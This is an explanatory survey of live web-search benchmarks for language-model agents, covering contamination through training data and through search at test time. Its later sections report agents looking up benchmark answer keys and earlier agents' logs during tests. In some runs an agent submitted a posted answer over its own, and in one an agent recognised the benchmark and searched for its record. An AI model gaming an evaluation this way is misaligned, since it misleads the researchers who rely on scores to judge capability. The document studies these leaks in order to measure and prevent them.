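# Testing language-model agents on live web search tasks that resist contamination

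## Search agents, benchmarks and the kinds of question they use

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by issuing web searches and opening pages over several steps. OpenAI and Google each offer one called Deep Research. Researchers compare such agents with benchmarks, which are sets of questions, each paired with a gold answer that counts as correct. An agent's score is the share of questions it gets right.

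A search agent's benchmark score is informative only if the agent needed to look for the answer and the gold answer is true on the day of the test. With a fixed list of questions and answers, both conditions become less likely to hold over time, because people copy the questions and answers onto web pages, developers train new models on those pages, and the facts change. A live benchmark is one whose makers renew its questions, answers or both, on a schedule or at the moment of the test.

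### One run of a search agent

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025), a benchmark of questions about recent news, includes the full instructions for its agent, which makes a run easy to follow. One of its sample questions asks for the total number of payloads on the two lunar landers that SpaceX launched on 15 January 2025. The agent receives the question and a description of the three actions it can take, which are to search, open a page, or finish. It writes out some reasoning before each action.

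The agent might begin with a query about the launch. The search engine returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract relevant to the query. Suppose the snippets name both landers but give the payload count for only one. The agent can then read one of the pages in full or search for the other lander by name. Once it has both counts, it adds them and gives a short answer, 16.

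Zhang and colleagues allowed five queries and five page visits per question, and an agent that went over either limit failed the question at once. Few runs needed that many. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking, the most accurate of the models in this set-up, averaged 3.3 searches and 2.6 visits. Other tests have much higher limits. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of harder questions that also depend on recent facts, allows up to 250 steps, after which the agent must give a final answer based on whatever it has gathered.

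### The scaffold around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. When it writes a search request, separate software has to send the query to a search engine and put the results into the model's next input. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, its prompt, and its limits on steps and searches. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it an "agent harness" and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

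A model's score can depend heavily on the search system it uses. GPT-5.2 answered 74% of 200 questions correctly in Zhang and colleagues' own scaffold and 90% through OpenAI's web search service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in their scaffold but only 40% through Anthropic's service. The cause of these gaps is uncertain because the companies disclose little about how their services work and the researchers could not hold the number of searches equal. Still, one score cannot capture the search ability of a model whose results can differ by 42 points on the same questions. A third model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 48%, but it failed to write its search and browsing requests in the required format on 44% of the questions. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would search in a scaffold that suited it.

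The scaffold also has to supply the current date, because a model has no clock and needs the date to resolve words like "yesterday". In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) put the exact current time into the prompt and instruct the agent to convert every relative time expression into a calendar date before it searches.

### How a judge model marks the answer

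Agents phrase their answers in many ways. The gold answer may be "16" while the agent writes that the landers carried sixteen payloads, and a character-by-character comparison would mark this wrong. Many benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the agent's answer matches the gold answer. The judge typically gets the question, the gold answer and the agent's answer. It does not look anything up, so if the gold answer is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too.

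The judge in Zhang and colleagues' test grades each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and its prompt explains the difference through examples. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, an answer with both names is correct in any order, even with some hedging. An answer with only one name is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Numbers must agree to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If the gold answer is 120k, 124k is correct because it rounds to 120k, but 113k is incorrect.

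Zhou and colleagues compared their judge with human markers three times on 109 answers and found agreement on 109, 109 and 108 of them, though all the answers came from a single model. Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found more errors in a larger check, in which people verified the marking of five models' answers to *FINSEARCHCOMP*, a benchmark of 635 financial questions. Their judge was right in 95.5% to 99.8% of cases on questions about the past, but in fewer than 92% on questions about current values such as share prices. Current values are harder to mark because a value may change between the agent's answer and the marking, and some data services report late, so the judge has to apply a margin of error instead of checking for one number. An error rate of about one in twelve makes a lead of two or three points between agents on questions about current values doubtful.

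Language-model judges also tend to favour answers from models in their own family. To avoid this bias, *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another financial benchmark, uses a judge from a family that does not appear on its leaderboard.

### BrowseComp, a fixed benchmark

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is the standard example of a fixed benchmark for search agents. It consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are short, hard to find and easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the question writers began with an answer, such as a person, place or thing, and then collected properties that together identified it. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor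 whose father had spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Reading a few biographies is enough to confirm the right title, but finding it requires working through a long list of cancelled series and the lives of the people in them.

The writers also had to show that each question was hard. According to the summary in *LakeQA* (2026), they ran up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

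Working backwards in this way guarantees that the intended answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit too, and they are very hard to rule out on the open web. *LiveBrowseComp*, which uses the same style of question, had four models search for other answers, eight times per question, and human verifiers checked every candidate. According to its description, even this procedure cannot guarantee that an answer is unique.

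When BrowseComp appeared, most of the systems OpenAI tried on it scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50%. About a year later, the eleven models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study scored between 51% and 77%. Human annotators in the same study, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30%. Researchers still use BrowseComp, and *QREF* (October 2026), a paper on improving search agents, reports results on all 1,266 questions. Other groups have built Chinese and Korean counterparts, as well as *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents.

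### What the model already knows

These scores may have risen for more than one reason, because a model can answer some questions from what it learned in training. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, the training data, by adjusting its parameters until it predicts that text well. The parameters are the numbers that determine the model's output, and the model's memory is whatever it can answer from them without looking anything up. The training cutoff is the date after which the main training data contain little or nothing. A model with a June cutoff can probably name the winner of a major election held that April, but it would need to search to find out who won one held that September.

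Cutoffs differ between models and are not exact. Developers keep training a model after the main run, and *LiveBrowseComp* warns that these later updates can add famous events to the model's parameters within days. Some facts also become public before their official date, through announcements and rumours.

A correct answer on a benchmark looks the same whether the agent found it or already knew it. An agent may suspect the answer from the start and use one search to confirm it. This is Zhang and colleagues' main objection to fixed questions. The objection is a practical one, because one model in the *LiveBrowseComp* study answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions within four attempts without any tools.

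### Static, time-bounded and time-varying questions

Whether memory helps depends a good deal on the kind of question. One example is a question about the share price of Beijing Automotive, a carmaker listed in Hong Kong.

A static question, such as "At what price did the company first sell its shares to the public?", has the same answer whenever it is asked. A time-bounded question, such as "What was the closing price on 14 September 2026?", concerns a stated date or period, and its answer is fixed once that period is over. A time-varying question, such as "What is the latest closing price?", has a correct answer that depends on when it is asked. Wang and colleagues use this last question as an example in their benchmark. They used the same wording on three consecutive days in September 2026, and the correct answer from the first day was wrong on the other two.

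Time-bounded questions become less resistant to contamination as they age. Until the market closed on 14 September, the second question had no answer, so no model could have learned it. The answer has been fixed since that evening and will eventually reach the training data. Time-bounded questions are therefore useful to benchmark makers who want recent material with answers that won't change. Zhang and colleagues, for example, test agents on news from the preceding two months but reject questions whose answers may still change, such as the number of victims of a recent disaster.

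Many benchmarks mix the three kinds of question. Hu and colleagues ask for IBM's latest closing price as well as for Starbucks's total assets on 27 September 2020. The kinds are also harder to separate than the share-price example suggests. *AssistantBench* (2024), an early set of realistic web tasks, sorted its tasks by how they depend on time. In 43.5% of them, a date in the question fixed the answer, as in a question about which Vanguard fund rose most between 2013 and 2023. Another 15.4% had answers that were very unlikely to change within a few years, such as which park with a playground is nearest to a certain museum. The remaining 41.1% concerned things like business details, which would probably stay the same for a year but not indefinitely. Questions in this last group look static when they are written but are time-varying, because their answers change slowly.

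Answers to questions about the past can also change, because statistical offices revise old figures. Hu and colleagues guard against this by accepting a range of values or by writing the reference date into the question.

### Leakage and staleness

A fixed question-answer pair can leak, meaning the answer gets into a model's training data or onto a page the agent can find during the test. It can also go stale when the world changes and the stored answer stops being true.

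Zhou and colleagues call these faults data leakage and knowledge obsolescence, and they are separate problems. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), the Korean benchmark in the BrowseComp style, accepts only questions whose answers do not change over time, which keeps it from going stale but does not prevent leakage. Most of the facts in BrowseComp are also old and unchanging, but *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose its questions and answers. An unpublished list of the latest closing prices has the opposite problem. It has not leaked, but most of it is wrong by the end of the next trading day.

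Leakage raises the score of an agent that has not really searched, while a stale gold answer lowers the score of an agent that searched well and found the current value. A time-varying question with a stored answer can have both faults at once, so that an agent is marked right for repeating the old leaked answer and wrong for finding today's. Wang and colleagues trace both faults to the practice of storing a question together with a literal answer.

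Benchmark makers can respond to contamination in three ways. They can replace the questions with new ones about events too recent for models to have learned the answers. They can keep a question and recompute its answer at the time of the test, usually with a gold program, which is code stored with the question that fetches or calculates the current value. Or they can ask about events that have not happened yet, so there is no answer to leak.

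## How fixed questions come to be answered from memory

A model can learn the answer to a benchmark question from its training data in two ways. The data may contain the question and its answer, which is called training contamination. Or it may contain only the facts behind the question, and the model may have learned enough of them to work out the answer. Developers have tools against the first problem but very few against the second, so a benchmark can stop testing search even if nobody leaks it.

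### Test items in the training data

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions on dataset hosts such as Hugging Face or in code repositories so that other people can use them, and copies spread from there. Papers quote some of the questions as examples, and research groups publish logs of their agents' runs, often with the question and the final answer. Developers who collect web text for training can pick up all of this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, mentions that developers also generate artificial training examples from benchmark problems, and that some public training datasets include test questions.

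*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge that a model memorises in this way internal leakage. It distinguishes this from external leakage, in which an agent finds the answer on the web during the test. Agents in the paper's tests reached pages containing reference answers and the solution logs of earlier agents, so this material is already on the open web.

The most direct evidence of training contamination comes from models that recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been through the main training run but not the later tuning. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write the test's next questions in order, with their answers. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble",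 from one of the original programming problems, and none of this text was in the prompt.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and the answer word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those problems without having seen them, but it would also miss any items the model had memorised and did not recite. None of the 20 benchmarks tests web search, so the study is only indirect evidence about BrowseComp.

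Contamination also happens during later tuning, even when developers try to prevent it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train on. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the tuning datasets. The Olmo team had filtered its data and was reporting results on this benchmark. It has since fixed the error. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot run the same search on their models.

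### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can search training data for it and discard every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench code in their own canary strings, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong. A single filter could then catch all of them, including benchmarks the developer had never heard of.

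This works only if developers apply the filter and people who copy the questions also copy the code, and neither is certain. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and so can the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model could hardly guess such a code, so documents containing it must have been in the training data. Those documents may not have been test files, because blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes include the code too.

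Google has chosen to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter for canary strings. This also catches questions that someone has pasted into a forum without the string. The post argues that Google's method is the weaker one. A developer could use both, since a search for known questions can't find a benchmark that is missing from the developer's list.

### Text-overlap checks

*K2-Horizon* describes one way to search training data for benchmark text. The developers indexed the runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) in the benchmark questions, then looked for these runs in every training document. When they found one, they extended the match token by token to see how much of the question the document contained. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents contained a match. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed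 the matching documents only for the 18 on which they report results.

Most of the matches they removed were near-exact copies, the easiest kind to find. Rewording a question leaves few runs of eight tokens intact, and translating it usually leaves none. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated across 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can pass an overlap check and still raise scores. The corpus was released without removing benchmark questions.

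To measure how much filters miss, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, then applied several developers' published filters. The best single filter removed 6.5% of these examples. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

Training on reworded examples raises scores. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half of the questions, which the model had not seen in any form. In a more realistic test, with four rewritten copies of each question per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen questions rose by about 10 to 11 points. The gain on unseen questions is probably smaller on search benchmarks, because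 learning the title of one television series does not help a model identify another in the way that practice on one logic problem can help with the next.

Developers can catch some reworded copies by having a language model compare training examples with test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check that shortlisted the most similar pairs, then had a judge model decide whether the training example copied the question, paraphrased it, or gave away its answer or method. The developers then removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the tuning data but matched 6% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

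### Questions that never leaked

All of these methods look for text that someone derived from a test question. They can't help when the model has learned the answer from ordinary sources. For example, one BrowseComp question asks about a television series of the 1990s and gives clues from the lives of its actors. Encyclopaedias and fan sites carry cast lists and biographies, and a model that has learned enough of them may be able to name the series even if no page contains the question. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the biographies themselves, which would make the model worse at other tasks.

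Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 82.9% for a DeepSeek model without internet access on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions published in 2017. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, none of the four base models recited more than 0.3% of the same benchmark. The two results come from different models, and a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it. But the gap is so large that most of the correct answers probably came from general knowledge rather than memorized questions.

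Models can answer many questions about changing facts from memory. FreshQA is a benchmark of fixed questions whose makers update the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on it without internet access, and the models scored between 55% and 74%. Even on the questions with fast-changing answers, they got 34% to 47% right. The researchers explain that many of the answers change slowly or predictably, so what a model learned a year ago is often still true. On the hard part of SealQA, a similar benchmark with more difficult questions, the models scored between 21% and 47%.

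### Three tests of how agents use their memory

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, reports three experiments on how much this knowledge contributes to search agents' scores.

The first was a closed-book test, in which six models answered questions from four benchmarks without any search tools. The benchmarks were BrowseComp; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model had four attempts at every question and got credit if any of them was right. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% (Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH), with a mean of 38.9%.

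A high score without search is unsurprising on Humanity's Last Exam, which mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. Counting the best of four attempts also raises the scores. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, but if it got each of those questions right only once in four tries, its average accuracy per attempt would be about 11%. The prompt also told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain.

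A closed-book test also can't distinguish leaked answers from general knowledge. The researchers emphasise general knowledge, but one of their results fits this explanation poorly. MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, though one would normally expect the larger model to know more. Contamination of MiniMax's training data could explain the result, but the researchers also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro without its step-by-step reasoning in this test, which could explain it too.

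In the second experiment, the models could search but could not find any support for the right answer. The researchers used *BrowseComp-Plus*, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, which has labels showing which documents contain the answer to each question or evidence for it. They removed all the documents with answers or evidence from the search index, leaving the irrelevant documents and the "hard negatives", which look relevant to the question but don't help to answer it. Every model did worse with this search engine than with no tools.

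| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Mean | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The third experiment, this time with the supporting documents available, traced each of the agents' search queries to where its key information had first appeared. A query comes from the model if, for example, an agent working on the television question thinks of a series and searches for its title, and from the search results if the agent reads an actor's name on a page and searches for that actor's other work. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% in the later rounds of a search.

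The researchers also measured how often agents used the evidence when a search returned a document that supported the right answer. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models they examined used it only 25% to 32% of the time.

The researchers call the pattern behind these results intrinsic knowledge dependence, meaning that an agent takes its hypotheses from memory and uses search mainly to confirm them. In their view, such an agent does well on a benchmark whose answers it partly knows, but its searches fail when the answer lies outside its knowledge, because it has no hypothesis to confirm.

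### Dependence, distraction or caution

The second experiment has the most striking result of the three, but there are at least two other possible explanations for it. One is that the hard negatives, which stayed in the index and look like good leads, distracted the agents. An agent that would have given the right answer from memory may have read several plausible pages about the wrong person or film and changed its answer. This is a weakness, but it is close to the opposite of relying too much on memory.

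The other explanation is caution. The prompt for the closed-book test asked for a best guess, while the default prompt for the search agents told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that recalled the right answer but found no support for it could reasonably withhold it. The researchers think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when the search results are uninformative. A user who wants a checked answer might prefer to hear that the agent couldn't confirm it, but the benchmark counts refusals as failures, the same as wrong answers.

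Unhelpful documents can make some models stop answering, which could account for part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) also used *BrowseComp-Plus*, but gave documents directly to four open models instead of letting them search. Gemma declined to answer in 8.5% of cases with no documents, and in 57.8% with documents that were on topic but lacked the answer. For Qwen3.5 the share rose from 2.0% to 41.8%. The other two models hardly changed, and one of them, Nemotron, almost never declined. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only questions that the models had first answered wrongly, and the mix of prompts differed somewhat between the two conditions. The study also used different models from the *LiveBrowseComp* study.

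The same study has evidence that models do stick to answers from memory. Pagadala and colleagues took a wrong answer that a model had given from memory, placed it in the conversation as the model's own earlier, confident reply, and then supplied passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower than with the same passages and no earlier reply. When a user insisted on the wrong answer instead, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss.

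The third experiment can also be interpreted in more than one way. People who are good at research also form hypotheses and test them, so a query that comes from the model isn't a fault in itself. The researchers describe no separate category for words taken from the question, although early queries probably contain many of them. Some agents may also never have read the evidence they didn't use. In part of their study, Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, and the agents often didn't open it. When they gave the agents the decisive passage directly, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an unhelpful passage. Part of the problem is therefore that agents open the wrong pages.

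A cleaner version of the second experiment would use the same prompt with and without search and count refusals separately from wrong answers. It would also include a condition where the search engine returns only irrelevant pages. If accuracy fell much less in that condition, distraction by the hard negatives would be the main cause.

### Separating memory from search in a score

A closed-book test makes it possible to estimate how well an agent searches when it doesn't already know the answer. Let m be the share of questions that a model can answer from memory, and let s be the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by searching. Its score is then

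score = m + (1 − m)s

The first term is what the model already knew, and the second is what search added. Dividing the second term by (1 − m) gives s.

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of questions from memory (m), and tools added 28.5 points, for a total of 73.0%. The gain came from the 55.5% of questions it couldn't answer from memory, so s is 28.5 / 55.5, or about 51%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had an m of only 20.4%, but tools added 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8%, so its s is 49.4 / 79.6, or about 62%. MiniMax has the higher total, but DeepSeek appears to be better at searching. These totals again count the best of four attempts. Averaged over the four attempts, DeepSeek also has a slightly higher total, 61.4% against 60.4%.

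The formula assumes that using tools never makes a model lose an answer it remembered. There is reason to doubt this, because MiniMax lost at least four-fifths of its remembered answers in the experiment with the supporting documents removed. Normal search should cause far fewer losses because the evidence is available, but even a moderate loss would change s. If search made MiniMax lose one in five remembered answers, it would keep 35.6 points from memory instead of 44.5. Search would then have supplied the other 37.4 points of its total, and s would rise to 67%. The same correction also puts DeepSeek at 67%, which removes the difference between the two models.

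There are two more reasons to be cautious about the comparison. DeepSeek took the closed-book test without step-by-step reasoning, so its m may be too low and its s too high. If reasoning had raised its m to 38%, its s would be about the same as MiniMax's. The two models also had different questions left to answer by searching. If MiniMax answered mostly the easier questions from memory, the ones it had left were harder.

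Even as rough estimates, these values of s count against the strongest form of the dependence argument. With tools, both models solved more than half of the BrowseComp questions that they had failed in all four attempts without tools. The models may have had hunches that did not appear in those attempts, but their searches clearly did not fail every time memory failed to supply the answer.

The formula also shows why a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models learn more. A 10-point improvement in s raises the score by 10 points when m is zero, but by only 5 when m is 50%. The score can also rise without any improvement in search. If s stays at 50%, an increase in m from 20% to 40% raises the score from 60% to 70%.

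### Why recent questions only delay the problem

Asking time-bounded questions about events after the models' training cutoffs makes m very small at first, but m grows with each new generation of models because their cutoffs are later.

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generated questions from facts that had changed on a known date, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and tested 12 models on changes from before and after their training cutoffs. Five of the models mostly had cutoffs around September 2022, and the other seven mostly had cutoffs around the end of 2023. A change in November 2022 was therefore too recent for most of the first group to have seen in training, but it came about a year before the second group's cutoffs, so those models could have learned the answer. The researchers had to create questions from a separate period for each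 group.

Most of the models did worse on changes after their cutoff, even though the prompt included an article with the answer. Mistral-Nemo, for example, chose the correct option from a list 91.0% of the time for changes before its cutoff and 85.5% for changes after it, while it chose the outdated option 6.4% and 13.3% of the time. For some models the decline began before the cutoff. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the writing about an event appears long after it happens, so training data includes less about the last months before a cutoff. A recent fact can therefore be almost absent from one model's training data but well covered in that of a model with a cutoff a year later.

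Even a single model can learn about famous events after its cutoff, through later tuning. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore excludes such events and uses obscure ones from the previous 90 days. This slows contamination, but obscure facts also end up in databases and archives that later models learn from.

A new question can also ask for knowledge that is already old. Wu and colleagues point out that benchmarks based on newly released exam questions or programming problems are often built without checking whether the knowledge behind them is new. Once the makers of a live benchmark publish its questions, people can copy them as they copied older ones. *LiveBrowseComp* is available on Hugging Face, so later models may learn its answers from ordinary sources or from the benchmark's files.

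## How an agent can find the answer key while searching

A search agent can find a benchmark's answers on the web during a test, even if its model never saw them in training. This is search-time contamination, which Pang and colleagues call external leakage. It comes from the same published datasets, papers and logs that contaminate training data. A search engine indexes a page that contains a test question and its answer. When an agent working on that question searches with some of its wording, the page matches closely because it contains the question. The agent then reads the answer in the snippet or on the page and repeats it.

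An early training cutoff doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer key, because the agent reads web pages on the day of the test. A model trained in 2023 can copy the answer to a question written in 2026. A closed-book test can't detect this copying because it removes the search tools the agent uses to find the answers. In the formula score = m + (1 − m)s, copied answers count toward s, so they look like successful searching.

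### The Scale AI study

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened on three benchmarks that developers were then using to compare search agents: Humanity's Last Exam; SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity because its interface let them block websites and filter pages by date.

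The paper counts a question as contaminated if the address of any retrieved page contains both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. On Humanity's Last Exam, 3.4% of questions met this criterion for each of the three agents. The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, so the paper's summary figure of about 3% is too high for SimpleQA. Hugging Face users need permission to open the Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA files, but anyone with access can upload an open copy, and the agents found such copies. In some runs, an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the posted one was different, and submitted the posted one.

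On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On GPQA, accuracy on the contaminated questions was no higher. These comparisons are weak evidence because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others. The researchers therefore ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The paper's summary calls this a drop of "approximately 15%", but the chart in Han and colleagues' paper plots the difference between the two accuracies, so the figure is in percentage points, not a share of the agents' correct answers.

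The effect on the whole benchmark is much smaller, because few questions are involved:

fall in total score = share of questions affected × fall in accuracy on those questions

On Humanity's Last Exam, 3.4% × 15 points is about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even one point can change the ranking on this benchmark, and note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not reverse that lead, but it could matter between models with closer scores.

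This estimate covers only copies on Hugging Face with recognisable addresses. To find out how much the rest of the web contributed, the researchers compared five settings: normal search, no search, search without Hugging Face, search of Hugging Face alone, and search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. With normal search, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as it did without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores hardly changed in any setting, probably because the models could answer most of the questions without searching.

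The date limit lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, although they stayed well above the scores without search. Nobody should need pages from after a benchmark's release to answer its questions, so some of the later pages may have contained leaked answers. But newer pages can also explain old facts better than earlier ones did, and Perplexity's filter depends on date information that many pages may lack. The experiment is therefore a reason to suspect more leaks, but it doesn't show how many there were.

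### Leaks on BrowseComp

BrowseComp questions need long searches, which give an agent more chances to come across a copy of the question. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues published an audit of five agents on this benchmark. A program flagged queries and page requests that mentioned benchmarks or their hosts, and a judge model checked whether the returned text closely matched the test question. A run counted as leaked only if both checks flagged it. The researchers then measured accuracy with a filter on web pages and with local answer files out of the agents' reach.

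| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, unprotected | Accuracy on those runs, protected | Total score, unprotected | Total score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
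| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points, about ten times the estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. The order of the five agents stayed the same, but Agents-A1 went from 1.8 points above the researchers' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, to 3.3 points below it. Pang and colleagues have an interest in that result, but they have released their filter, so other groups can repeat the test.

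The figures for Agents-A1 also show why the protected run matters. In the unprotected run, its accuracy was 91.6% on the leaked questions and, by calculation, about 60% on the others, a gap of 32 points. When the agent could no longer reach the leaks, its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 45 points. The gap understates the effect of the leaks because the leaked questions were harder than average for this agent. Perhaps it looked for the benchmark's files after ordinary searches had failed. For BigBang-V1 and Apodex-mini, the leaked questions were easier than average, so the same comparison overstates the effect.

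The agents found answers in dataset records, the logs of earlier agents, case studies in research papers, and a GitHub discussion where someone had pointed out a misspelled gold answer. A log can be more useful to an agent than an answer key because it may include the earlier agent's queries, evidence and reasoning as well as its answer. Publishing the log of one test can therefore contaminate the next, and Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would shorten the life of benchmarks.

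An agent may reach a leaked answer without needing it. In one run, an agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a record with the answer. It had already found the same answer on independent pages.

Anthropic's corrections to its own BrowseComp scores provide some evidence on how often strong agents need leaked answers to solve the problems. In March 2026 the company applied an improved check to the logs of two models. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the check found three more "unintended solutions" in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent set-up, where one agent delegates work to others, the check found 11 such solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems instead of marking them wrong.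 Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong instead of rerunning the problems, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points rather than 0.24. Rerunning is fairer to an agent that could have found the answer without the leak, but it takes more compute and works only if the new blocklist covers every copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the leaks more often. Anthropic reports that only five of its 11 answers were still correct in the second run, and its multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. In its best single-agent run, the check found nine more cases, lowering the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

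### Finding the benchmark without finding the answer

Looking only at web addresses makes it easy to overcount leaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish between a search result that points to a benchmark or question bank, a page that contains the question without its answer, and a page that contains both. They studied medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums reprint in large numbers, and ran most of their tests on the open agent Tongyi Deep Research.

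Suspicious web addresses in the search results are a poor guide to whether an agent gained anything from them. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions, such addresses appeared for 41% of the questions, but the agent found an explicit answer for only 1%. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, it found an explicit answer for 24%. Accuracy was higher on questions with suspicious addresses on four of the study's six benchmarks and lower on the other two.

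Explicit answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it saw the gold answer and 79% of the time just after. The 19% figure is too low as a measure of what the agent knew, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer. Some websites also listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which at first led the agent to choose the wrong letter.

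Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those without a suspicious address (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard and that every suspicious address is a leak. The agent saw an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can't have added more than two points. The detector may have missed a few cases, since it found 83% of the explicit leaks that human checkers identified on another benchmark, but these would not explain the rest of the difference.

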